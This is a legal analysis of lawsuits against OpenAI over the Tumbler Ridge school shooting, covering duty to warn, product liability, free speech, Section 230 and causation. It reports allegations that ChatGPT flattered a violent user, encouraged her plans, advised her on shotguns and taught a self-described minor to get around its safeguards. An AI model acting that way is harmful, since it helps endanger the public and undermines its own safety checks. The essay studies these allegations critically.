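The same court narrowed the duty in 1980, in a case about a juvenile offender who had threatened to kill a young child in his neighbourhood but had not said which one. Alameda County released him into his mother's custody, and within a day he killed a neighbour's son. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the local police, the neighbourhood's parents or his mother, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. This precedent is unhelpful to the Tumbler Ridge families, but they can answer that the court was partly protecting programmes that release offenders for rehabilitation, a concern that does not arise for a software company.

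In 1985 California's legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Since a further change in 2013, therapists can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police, according to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) by Lior, a law professor at Drexel University. She counts 29 American states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit it, and four that recognise no such duty.

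If Van Rootselaar had told a Californian therapist in June 2025 what she reportedly told ChatGPT, the therapist might not have been liable for staying silent. Mother Jones reported that she described scenarios set in a famous mall, but unnamed shoppers are not obviously identifiable victims, and she attacked a school elsewhere. The plaintiffs can reply that the 1985 law protects only therapists, and that police can visit a suspect without knowing the intended victim.

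### What makes a relationship special?

In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that universities have a special relationship with their students during classes and closely related activities. A student at the University of California, Los Angeles, had stabbed a classmate in a chemistry laboratory in 2009, after staff learned that he was hearing voices and believed other students were insulting him.

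It identified several common features of such relationships. One side depends for protection on the other, which has more control over the means of providing it. The relationship has clear limits, so the duty covers a defined group rather than the whole public. Often the side with the duty also benefits from the relationship, as a shop benefits from its customers.

*Brown* then set out a procedure for deciding whether a duty exists. Three athletes alleged that their taekwondo coach had sexually abused them as teenagers and that two organisations had failed to protect them. Lower courts had been using different methods in such cases, and some would find a duty simply because the harm was foreseeable and other policy reasons supported one. Kruger rejected that approach. A plaintiff must first show a special relationship or another recognised basis for a duty. If the plaintiff does so, the judge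 then considers whether policy reasons should limit that duty.

Even if OpenAI had every reason to expect violence, foreseeability alone would not give it a duty to protect people from one of its users. This weakens the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' case, since much of the public argument about OpenAI concerns what it could have foreseen.

### OpenAI's relationship with its user

The victims had no known relationship with OpenAI that would entitle them to its protection, so the plaintiffs need to show that the company had a duty because of its relationship with the shooter. Kruger defined this kind of relationship as one that "entails an ability to control" the dangerous person's conduct.

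OpenAI had some control, since it set the rules for using ChatGPT, could read the messages and could close the account. In *Brown*, the appeals court had found a special relationship between USA Taekwondo and the coach because the organisation registered him, disciplined him and eventually barred him. It found no such relationship for the United States Olympic Committee, which could regulate USA Taekwondo but had no comparable control over the coach. The state's highest court approved the method without saying whether the lower court had applied it correctly.

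Like USA Taekwondo, OpenAI could discipline and expel the person who did the harm. But the coach's registration with USA Taekwondo gave him access to the athletes he abused, whereas OpenAI did not control Van Rootselaar's access to the school, and closing her account did not stop her. The plaintiffs can answer that Moore, the therapist in *Tarasoff*, had little physical control over Poddar either, since Poddar was a voluntary outpatient. The court inferred the duty from Moore's professional role, so whether OpenAI had a similar duty depends heavily on whether ChatGPT's role was similar.

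Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, thinks it is difficult to hold OpenAI liable for failing to alert the police because, under current law, a chatbot does not have the special relationship with a user that a therapist has with a patient, according to Kitson's summary of his view. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University says therapists are trained to assess threats, hold licences and answer to strict legal standards, while AI companies lack that expertise and accountability.

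Choi's view is the safer reading of existing law. Courts have based special relationships on roles such as parent, employer, innkeeper and doctor, and a company that sells a general-purpose program to hundreds of millions of people does not fit easily among them. Someone who uses ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet has no more of a relationship with OpenAI than with the company that made the spreadsheet software. Gebala's lawyers would have to persuade Corley to consider how this particular user used ChatGPT, and Altman's remark that people treat it as a therapist.

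Sharma's objection is easier to answer. A company can hire trained people, and it would be strange if OpenAI could escape a duty by not hiring them. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's reviewers did conclude that the user was a credible threat, so their case does not rely only on what an expert would have noticed. In *Tarasoff*, Justice Stanley Mosk refused to make therapists liable for failing to predict violence, because he thought such predictions unreliable, but he agreed that the parents could sue because the therapists had actually predicted it. The same compromise would fit this case, although it would not resolve the lack of a recognised relationship.

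Altman has suggested that conversations with AI might get legal protection, as conversations with a therapist do. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, has replied that even therapists' confidentiality does not necessarily hold when harm is pending, according to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). If OpenAI wanted the same protection as therapists, it would have trouble rejecting that exception.

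Lior concludes from the comparison that a duty to warn should instead be easier to impose on an AI company than on a therapist. A therapist who warns someone has to break a professional promise, whereas an AI company owes its users much weaker confidentiality. The result would be uncomfortable for users, who would be confiding in a company with some of a therapist's duty to report them but much less of a therapist's duty to keep their secrets.

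### A duty taken on by reviewing chats

People who choose to help someone must do it with reasonable care, even if they had no duty to help. Lawyers call this a voluntary undertaking. A passer-by can legally ignore a drowning man, but may be liable if he abandons a rescue after his attempt has kept others from helping.

The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI similarly took on the job of looking out for dangerous users when it scanned messages for violence, had employees investigate and kept a procedure for calling the police. They could then argue that it did this job badly.

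California courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly performing a service it undertook only if it should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect others. In addition, the carelessness must have increased the risk, someone must have relied on the defendant's undertaking, or the defendant must have taken over a duty that somebody else owed the victim. In 2000 the state's highest court rejected a claim against developers who were late installing traffic lights at a dangerous junction, because the delay had not made the junction more dangerous.

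OpenAI can make the same argument about its silence. The people of Tumbler Ridge would have been no better off if OpenAI had never looked at the account. None of them is known to have relied on OpenAI for protection, and the RCMP did not know about the review, so it cannot have relaxed its own efforts because of it.

OpenAI's published promises do not help the plaintiffs much either. Its August 2025 policy did not firmly commit to calling the police, and it came out two months after the company decided not to call them in this case. The plaintiffs could still cite the policy to challenge OpenAI's handling of the second account. Altman promised reforms after the attack, so nobody could have relied on those promises before it.

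An undertaking is also limited in scope. Kruger cited an earlier case in which highway patrol officers who stopped to help an injured driver did not thereby take on a duty to preserve evidence for her lawsuit. By the same logic, a company that reviews accounts to enforce its own rules may have promised only to enforce those rules. Unless internal documents show that OpenAI committed to protecting the public, the undertaking argument looks like the plaintiffs' weakest.

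### A duty because ChatGPT raised the danger

The rule about strangers protects people who did not create the danger. Kruger wrote in a footnote that it does not excuse a defendant whose own conduct increased the risk, and that the plaintiff then does not need to show a special relationship. The test is whether the defendant's "entire conduct" created a risk, so OpenAI cannot avoid that test simply by calling its June decision an omission.

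California courts have applied this to words that led other people to do harm. In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing the driver. In 1975 the state's highest court held that the station had a duty to the dead man, although it had no relationship with him and the teenagers were driving. It also rejected the station's free-speech defence.

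OpenAI's lawyers can point to more recent cases about technology. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled in the case of a man who died after using a website to find heroin, which turned out to contain fentanyl. His mother argued that the site's recommendations and notifications helped connect him with the dealer. The court found no duty, because those features worked the same way whatever users were discussing and did not create the risk.

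ChatGPT differs from that website because it writes the replies itself. If it encouraged a user's violent plans, as the plaintiffs allege, it did more than carry messages between strangers. But it would have been encouraging one user in a conversation, whereas the radio station urged all its listeners to join a race. Replies that urged Van Rootselaar on would help the plaintiffs' case more than factual answers she could have found elsewhere. The advice about shotguns and evading safeguards that The Canadian Press summarised would fall somewhere between the two.

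This argument would most naturally support a duty to make ChatGPT's replies safer, and less clearly a duty to call the police. The plaintiffs could cite the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that California judges consult but do not have to follow. Under one of its rules, people whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk, even blamelessly, must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm. For example, a driver who spills oil on a road through no fault of their own should still warn other drivers.

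Timing is the main difficulty, as it is for the aiding and abetting claim, because the reported advice came through the second account, after the June 2025 review. The plaintiffs need evidence that ChatGPT was already reinforcing the user's violent ideas in June. Otherwise they have to argue that if a company knows a user is dangerous and lets her return, it must take care over what its product tells her. That argument is reasonable, but it goes beyond a failure to warn.

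### Should the duty be narrow?

If Corley finds any basis for a duty to protect, California law requires her to consider whether to limit it. The factors include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, how blameworthy that conduct was, whether a duty would prevent future harm, and how it would burden the defendant and affect the community.

Making one phone call is easy, but a duty to warn that covered every AI company could have serious drawbacks, because a chatbot company has millions of users, far more than a therapist has patients. Lior warns that a broad duty could encourage companies to watch their users more closely and pass sensitive information to governments. Kitson reported that Jenin Younes, a civil rights lawyer, thinks compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. Chinmayi Sharma adds that biased monitoring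 tools could unfairly flag members of minority groups, and people who expect to be reported may stop using chatbots to talk about their mental health.

Lior proposes a narrow duty focused on conversations that a company's automated systems have already flagged as dangerous. She considers the OpenAI case relatively straightforward because a classifier flagged the account and people then reviewed it. A duty limited to such cases would require no new surveillance, and judges could treat the matter as ordinary negligence without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product or how its model produced a particular reply.

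If a duty to warn begins when an employee reads a flagged conversation, companies might try to avoid it by employing fewer people to read such conversations. Lior expects courts to reject this wilful blindness, now that there is clear evidence of serious harm.

A lawsuit against Google shows why the exact trigger for a duty to warn would matter. In March 2026 a father alleged that Google's chatbot, Gemini, had encouraged his son, Jonathan Gavalas, to kill himself. According to Lior's description of the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. A duty triggered by an automated flag could cover that case, but one triggered by human review would not, unless the father could show that somebody at Google had read the conversations.

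### What privacy law allowed

OpenAI could hardly argue that privacy law prevented it from reporting a real emergency. The Stored Communications Act, which OpenAI has cited to keep the chat logs sealed, lets a provider give messages to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay (18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8)).

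The exception permits disclosure but does not require it. By contrast, Congress has created a reporting duty in another federal law, which requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about. The exception's words "without delay" may help explain why OpenAI chose a threshold that required an imminent risk.

The Act defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local body, so the exception does not clearly cover sending messages directly to the RCMP. A cautious company could send them to the FBI, which could alert the Canadian police. Corley has already found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

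Two provisions of PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, similarly allow disclosure without requiring it. Section 7(3)(e) lets an organisation disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The organisation must then notify the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. Section 7(3)(d) lets an organisation disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that is about to happen.

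Such permissions can still influence a judge. When the court decided *Tarasoff*, California already had an exception to therapists' privilege for dangerous patients. Tobriner cited it to show that lawmakers did not always put confidentiality ahead of saving lives, but the court based the duty on the therapist's relationship with the patient.

### The same question in Canada

If Corley sends the cases to British Columbia, or applies its law to this issue, the plaintiffs will face a similar problem. In the podcast episode *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy*, Tighe and Thiele discuss the case in terms of the Canadian principles of reasonably foreseeable harm and duty of care. Before recognizing a new kind of duty, Canadian judges also ask whether the relationship between the two sides was close enough to make the duty fair, and then whether wider policy reasons count against it.

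The leading case on failing to control someone else is the Supreme Court of Canada's 2006 decision in *Childs v. Desormeaux*. A guest drove home drunk from a private party and injured a teenager, who sued the hosts, but the court found that the hosts owed her no duty. It described three situations in which people may have to act: when they invite others into an obvious risk they created or control, when they supervise someone vulnerable (as a teacher does), and when they perform a public function or run a business that carries responsibilities to the public.

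The business category gives the plaintiffs an argument that California's list of special relationships does not. Canadian bars can owe a duty to people injured by their drunk customers, partly because bars profit from selling alcohol and can watch how much each customer drinks. The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI also profits from its users, monitors them and sells something that can make a dangerous person worse. OpenAI would answer that ChatGPT's effect on would-be killers is not well established, unlike alcohol's effect on drivers.

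A 1999 case from British Columbia helps somewhat to clarify the meaning of "imminent". A man accused of attacking a prostitute had told a psychiatrist hired by his lawyer that he planned to kill other prostitutes in Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to disclose this because the danger to an identifiable group was clear, serious and imminent. It said a threat can be urgent even if the person might not act on it for some time. By that standard, eight months between a warning sign and an attack would not necessarily rule out an imminent threat. But the court decided whether the psychiatrist could speak, and did not hold that a victim could have sued him for keeping quiet.

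## Can ChatGPT be a defective product, and did it cause the attack?

ChatGPT can probably count as a product for at least some of the Tumbler Ridge claims, and its tendency to agree with users is the most promising design defect for the plaintiffs to allege. Causation is harder to establish, because the plaintiffs must prove that a police report or a safer chatbot would probably have prevented the killings. The public evidence does not yet prove either. No jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot is defective, so most of the guidance comes from early rulings in other cases, several of them about suicides.

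### The two tests for a design defect

In 1963 the California Supreme Court ruled that a man injured by a power tool could recover damages from its maker without proving that the maker had been careless. Lawyers call this strict liability. In 1969 the court extended it to bystanders, so the Tumbler Ridge victims can rely on it even if they never used ChatGPT.

The court set out two tests for a design defect in 1978, in a case about a man hurt while operating a loader on a building site. A plaintiff has to meet only one of them.

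Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. The test applies only where jurors can judge from everyday experience. In 1994 the court gave the example of a car, which people expect not to explode while idling at a stoplight. Few people know how a car's frame should bend in a particular crash, so a claim about that requires expert witnesses and falls under the other test.

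The risk-benefit test weighs a design's dangers against its advantages. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had. Under an unusual California rule, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. OpenAI would then have to defend its design choices in detail.

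### Testing the alleged flaws

Edelson PC brought Raine v. OpenAI over a 16-year-old's suicide. The boy's parents rely on the argument that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post in a Minnesota law journal.

The same argument would apply to the most shocking allegation in the Tumbler Ridge cases, that ChatGPT taught a self-described minor how to get around its safeguards. Most people would not expect a chatbot to do that, and they don't need an expert to reach that conclusion. It is less obvious how firmly a chatbot should challenge someone who is writing a violent story, so Judge Corley might decide that jurors need experts for that question and allow only the risk-benefit test.

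**Agreeing with the user** is the flaw OpenAI would find hardest to defend under that test, because flattery makes a chatbot more pleasant but does little for anyone's work or health. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering, and in August it presented GPT-5 as less sycophantic. The plaintiffs could cite GPT-5 as evidence that a safer design was feasible. Federal rules generally stop plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove a defect, but GPT-5 came out six months before the attack. OpenAI could answer that nobody knows how to remove the tendency completely, and that a chatbot trained to argue with everyone would be a worse product.

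**Remembering past chats** is a weaker candidate for a defect. Plaintiffs in other chatbot cases complain about persistent memory and features that keep people engaged, according to Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026). Memory may make a chatbot feel more like a confidant, but it also saves users from repeating details such as their allergies or work projects, and it could help the chatbot detect that someone is becoming dangerous. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would also have to show that Van Rootselaar had memory turned on and that it affected the replies she got.

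It is hard to call ChatGPT defective just for continuing to discuss violence, because many writers need the subject. Rather than a complete ban, the plaintiffs would do better to propose that ChatGPT stop helping when a user combines violent fantasies with practical questions about real weapons. This limit would sometimes frustrate an innocent writer but would not affect most fiction.

OpenAI's decision not to call the police is harder to describe as a design defect, because employees made it. The plaintiff in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate, according to PBS. That argument fits the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second ChatGPT account better than the first, because OpenAI's system did alert its staff to the first.

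### Is ChatGPT a product?

Strict liability applies to products, but a company that provides a service is normally liable only if it was careless. OpenAI has told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Older cases give OpenAI some support, because courts generally do not treat ideas and information as products. In 1991 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. In 2002 another federal appeals court rejected claims by the parents of three girls whom a 14-year-old had shot dead at a Kentucky school. The parents had sued companies behind video games, a film and websites that they blamed for influencing him.

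The first major ruling on chatbots, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), went mostly the other way. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months in intimate conversations with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided that the app was a product for claims arising from its design, but not for claims arising from the ideas expressed in it.

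Conway's examples of design choices included failing to check users' ages and giving the characters human mannerisms. She accepted that the conversations themselves may ultimately have harmed the boy, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

Her distinction is useful to the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs but hard to apply to sycophancy, which appears only in the words ChatGPT produces. The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI trained this tendency into ChatGPT before Van Rootselaar typed anything. That argument seems right for a general tendency but is less convincing for a single answer, such as the reported one about shotguns, where the complaint is mainly about the information given.

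Courts in California disagree about whether software is a product. In March 2026 a jury found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in a negligence case over social media. But the judge had decided that social media platforms are not products, so the jury never considered the product liability claims, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In 2023 a federal judge in Corley's district examined the platforms' features one at a time and found that some were enough like physical products to be treated as products. Corley does not have to follow either decision. The Meta verdict suggests that the families could lose the argument about products and still win by proving that OpenAI was careless in designing ChatGPT.

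### Does the First Amendment protect ChatGPT's replies?

The First Amendment protects people's right to receive ideas as well as to express them. Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She cited a 2024 opinion in which U.S. Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person is still making an expressive choice when an AI system decides what to remove from a website.

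Conway left open whether chatbots have free-speech protection, so headlines saying they have none went too far. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) supported an early appeal. The technology law scholar Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's could give plaintiffs "false hope". Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

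Courts will probably give chatbot output some protection as speech. Otherwise a government could forbid chatbots to criticise it, which would deprive millions of people of information they want. But protected speech can still lead to liability. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer had followed its instructions. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had shot himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne, because the singer had not tried to bring about an immediate suicide.

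ChatGPT's replies to Van Rootselaar fall between the manual and the songs. OpenAI did not set out to help killers, but a private answer to one troubled person is more like personal advice than a record sold to the public. The plaintiffs therefore have a better chance with replies that encouraged her than with fiction or facts about guns. OpenAI's free-speech defence is weaker still against the claim that it should have called the police, because that claim concerns its failure to speak.

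Other courts have not settled the matter. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow suing over the Florida State shooting argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a defamation suit over false statements by its AI. That decision offers the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs only modest help, because people could sue over defamatory speech long before chatbots existed.

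### Does Section 230 protect OpenAI?

Section 230 is a 1996 American law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a forum member posts a threat, for example, the victim generally cannot sue the forum for publishing it. The website in the 2019 heroin case also won under Section 230, because its users had written the posts.

ChatGPT writes its own replies, which makes this defence much weaker for OpenAI, because a company loses the protection for content it helped to create, even in part. Neither Van Rootselaar nor the writers of the training text composed the replies she received, though OpenAI could argue that the user's request and the training text both came from other people.

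The plaintiffs can also argue that they are suing over OpenAI's design, not anything it published. In 2021 the appeals court that covers California accepted a similar argument from parents whose sons died in a high-speed car crash. The parents blamed a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed, and the court allowed the suit because it concerned the company's own product.

Courts have said little about Section 230 and chatbots. The defendants in Garcia relied mainly on the First Amendment and the argument that their app was a service rather than a product. According to McIntyre, OpenAI's November motion in the Tumbler Ridge cases focuses on free speech and the argument that it had no duty to warn.

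### Would a police report have prevented the attack?

Under California law, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI's failure to call the police was a substantial factor in the deaths. It usually cannot be one if the attack would have happened anyway, so they have to show that the police would more likely than not have prevented it. California courts have refused to compensate patients who lost a 50 percent or smaller chance of recovery through a doctor's mistake, so a 30 percent chance of stopping the attack would probably not be enough. At trial, British Columbia would have to prove more than its allegation that one call "could have" prevented the tragedy.

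A report to the RCMP could have been more likely to fail than to prevent the attack, even if each step after it was likely to succeed. Police would have had to match the report to the right household, send someone, find grounds to act, and do something that still made a difference in February. If each of those four steps had an 80 percent chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded, the chance of all four succeeding would be only about 41 percent (0.8⁴). These numbers are made up, and police could have prevented the attack in more than one way, for example by removing guns or by getting her treatment.

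Both sides can use the household's history. OpenAI can argue that one more warning would have changed little, because officers already knew the home from mental-health calls, a fire, and guns they had seized and returned.

The plaintiffs can reply that a person's history makes a new warning more serious. An officer who received a report about days of violent messages would have had much more reason to act at this address than at the home of someone the police didn't know. The earlier seizure also shows that local police were willing to take guns from the house.

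Officers would have had legal powers to intervene. Canada's Criminal Code lets police get a warrant to seize a person's weapons if having them endangers others, and a judge can then ban that person from having weapons for up to five years. A judge can also restrict a gun owner who lives with someone under such a ban. British Columbia's Mental Health Act lets police take people to a doctor if they appear to have a mental disorder and are likely to endanger themselves or others. An initial involuntary hospital stay normally lasts no more than a month, so one that began in June would probably have ended long before February. Continued treatment or a weapons ban would have had a better chance of preventing the attack.

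There is a large gap in the evidence about the guns. If Van Rootselaar got the main gun used at the school from outside the home, another search of the house might not have kept it from her. The RCMP says it never seized that gun, but the allegation that it returned a gun she later used could still be true, because she reportedly took two guns to the school.

It is also unclear whether the police returned the seized guns before or after OpenAI reviewed her account. If they returned them after the review, a report from OpenAI might have persuaded them to keep the guns. If they had already returned them, they would have needed grounds to seize them again.

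On the current evidence, a jury could reasonably decide either way. Records of how the RCMP handled similar tips would help settle the question, as would testimony from officers who knew the family. The uncertainty is less of a problem for the plaintiffs at this stage, because Corley only has to decide whether their account is plausible.

### Did ChatGPT's replies contribute?

Even if the police could not have stopped Van Rootselaar, the families could win the product claims by showing that a defect in ChatGPT made her more likely to attack or made the attack deadlier. They do not have to show that the defect was the only cause.

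Her Roblox game suggests that her interest in mass shootings extended beyond ChatGPT. OpenAI will presumably argue that she would have attacked without a chatbot, or would have used a competitor's. Its lawyers made a similar argument in Raine. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accused the family of quoting the boy's chats selectively and referred to "difficult facts" about his mental health and life circumstances.

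Factual advice is weak evidence of causation if the user could easily have found it elsewhere. To link ChatGPT's reported answer about shotguns to the deaths, the plaintiffs would have to show that it affected which guns the shooter chose or how she used them. They would also have to show a similar link between the advice about the 3D-printed accessory and the attack.

Constant encouragement would be harder to get from a web search than technical information. If she hesitated in the logs and ChatGPT reassured her, that could be stronger evidence than any technical information it gave her. OpenAI would have a stronger case if she sounded equally determined throughout or ignored repeated suggestions to get help.

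### When does a killer's choice break the chain?

Van Rootselaar chose to kill, and the law sometimes treats such a choice as a superseding cause, a later event so independent or unexpected that it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. A defendant may therefore not be legally responsible for a death even if it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct.

Someone else's crime does not automatically break the chain of causation. If the defendant's conduct was careless because of the danger of a crime, that crime does not relieve the defendant of liability. In a 2013 case, a teenager had thrown a piece of concrete from an overpass through a truck's windshield, injuring the driver. A California appeals court focused on whether the manufacturer could have foreseen objects striking the windshield, not whether it could have foreseen that particular crime.

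Foreseeability therefore helps the plaintiffs more here than in the argument over OpenAI's duty. They need to show that violence against other people was the kind of harm that made OpenAI's conduct unreasonable, not that OpenAI could have predicted the date or the school. OpenAI had banned the account over violent messages, so it is hard to call violence by this user wholly unexpected.

The Kentucky school case is OpenAI's best precedent on this point. The appeals court found that the companies could not have foreseen the boy's reaction to their games and films, and that his decision to kill was a superseding cause. But those companies knew nothing about him and sold the same material to everyone, whereas OpenAI's staff had read Van Rootselaar's messages and ChatGPT wrote its replies to her individually. OpenAI can still argue that too much happened between its decision and the attack, since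 eight months passed and she used a second account.

OpenAI's knowledge matters even more for the claim that it aided and abetted the shooter. In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against Twitter over a terrorist attack, partly because the terrorists had used the same services as everybody else. But Conway allowed Garcia's aiding and abetting claim against Google, because Google had allegedly known about the technology's dangers from its research and provided services tailored to Character Technologies. She cited a case in which a bank's investigator had noticed unusual activity in a fraudster's accounts, supporting an inference that the bank knew about the fraud. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could compare OpenAI's reviewers to that investigator, though the bank's customer was already committing the fraud and Van Rootselaar had not yet attacked anyone.

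Even if OpenAI loses, a jury could assign most of the fault to the killer. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for losses such as pain and suffering. If OpenAI were 10 percent at fault, it would owe $1 million of a $10 million award for such losses. It could still have to pay all of a survivor's medical costs and lost earnings, which would matter greatly to someone with a permanent brain injury.

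### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. According to PBS, she alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest.

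Joshi's lawyers argue that ChatGPT should have recognised the danger from the conversation as a whole. Brown objects in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) that ChatGPT gave neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously suggest murder. Both could be right about different parts of the exchange. A question about when a building is busy is ordinary on its own but more worrying alongside questions about guns and shootings.

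OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit and two others. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known Ikner's plans and had no duty to warn. It also denies liability for the criminal use of factual information. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

The argument that OpenAI knew nothing would be much weaker in Tumbler Ridge, where employees had reviewed the shooter's account before the attack. If the Florida judge dismisses the suits because OpenAI knew nothing about Ikner, the families in California can point out that difference. A ruling that ChatGPT is not a product would be worse for them, although it would not bind Corley. If Joshi wins on duty, that might not help them much, because Florida recognises a broader duty than California. In Garcia, Conway found no special relationship but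 still found a duty, because the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that it could control.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 into whether OpenAI had facilitated the shooting, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. OpenAI does not appear to have been charged. To convict the company of helping a murderer, prosecutors would normally have to prove a guilty state of mind beyond a reasonable doubt, which is much harder than proving carelessness in a civil suit. A decision not to charge OpenAI would therefore be weak evidence about whether it is liable in Tumbler Ridge.

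### Florida's civil suit

The Associated Press (2026) reported that Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, claiming they had concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT aggressively. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and deceptive trade practices. Florida is seeking damages, a court order and penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Its complaint cites both the Florida State shooting and the death of the boy in Raine.

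The suit still appears to be pending, and other states have since taken similar action. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that on 14 October eight attorneys general, including those of Arizona and Nebraska, announced separate suits that share lawyers and long passages of text.

These states can seek penalties for misleading consumers without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular killing. British Columbia also accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, but its task is harder because it wants the company to pay for the consequences of one attack, so it must link OpenAI's conduct to that attack. The state suits could still help the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs if they make internal documents about ChatGPT's design public.

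### Raine and the other California cases

The parents in Raine allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family and call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In February 2026, a state court in San Francisco coordinated the case with eleven others against OpenAI. The plaintiffs blame a "sycophantic design" and a lack of safety features, according to the National Law Review. These cases do not appear to have produced a ruling yet on whether ChatGPT was defective.

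A ruling for the Raines could help the Tumbler Ridge families, since both cases concern GPT-4o and a similar alleged flaw. Causation would be easier to prove in Raine in one way, because the person ChatGPT allegedly influenced is the one who died. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also have to link that influence to the shooter's decision to kill other people. But OpenAI blamed the death of the Raines' son partly on his own misuse of ChatGPT, and it cannot say the same of the children attacked at school.

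A closer comparison is the killing of Suzanne Adams by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then killed himself. A suit in state court concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and another, in the same federal court as the Tumbler Ridge cases, concerns his suicide. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss the federal suit in favour of the state one. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. The suit over Adams's death may give California courts an earlier chance to decide whether OpenAI can be liable when a user kills someone else.

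## Can real threats be found among ordinary chats?

AI companies can find users who write about violence, but no known method reliably picks out the few who will attack someone. Attackers are so rare that even an excellent search of all users would flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. Searches become more accurate when a company looks at months of behaviour, and more accurate still when someone can compare the chats with what police, relatives or teachers know. OpenAI can point to this difficulty in its defence, but it applies less to Van Rootselaar's first account, because employees had already read her messages and some had found them alarming.

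### Why rare events are hard to detect

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has one billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its classifier catches 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 99 planners and about one million harmless people, so roughly one flag in 10,000 would be correct.

Now suppose employees review every flagged account, keeping 95 percent of the true cases and 1 percent of the false ones. They would report about 94 planners to the police, along with about 10,000 harmless people.

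| Stage | Planning an attack | Harmless | Share planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | about 1 billion | 0.00001% |
| After the classifier | 99 | about 1 million | about 0.01% |
| After human review | about 94 | about 10,000 | about 0.9% |

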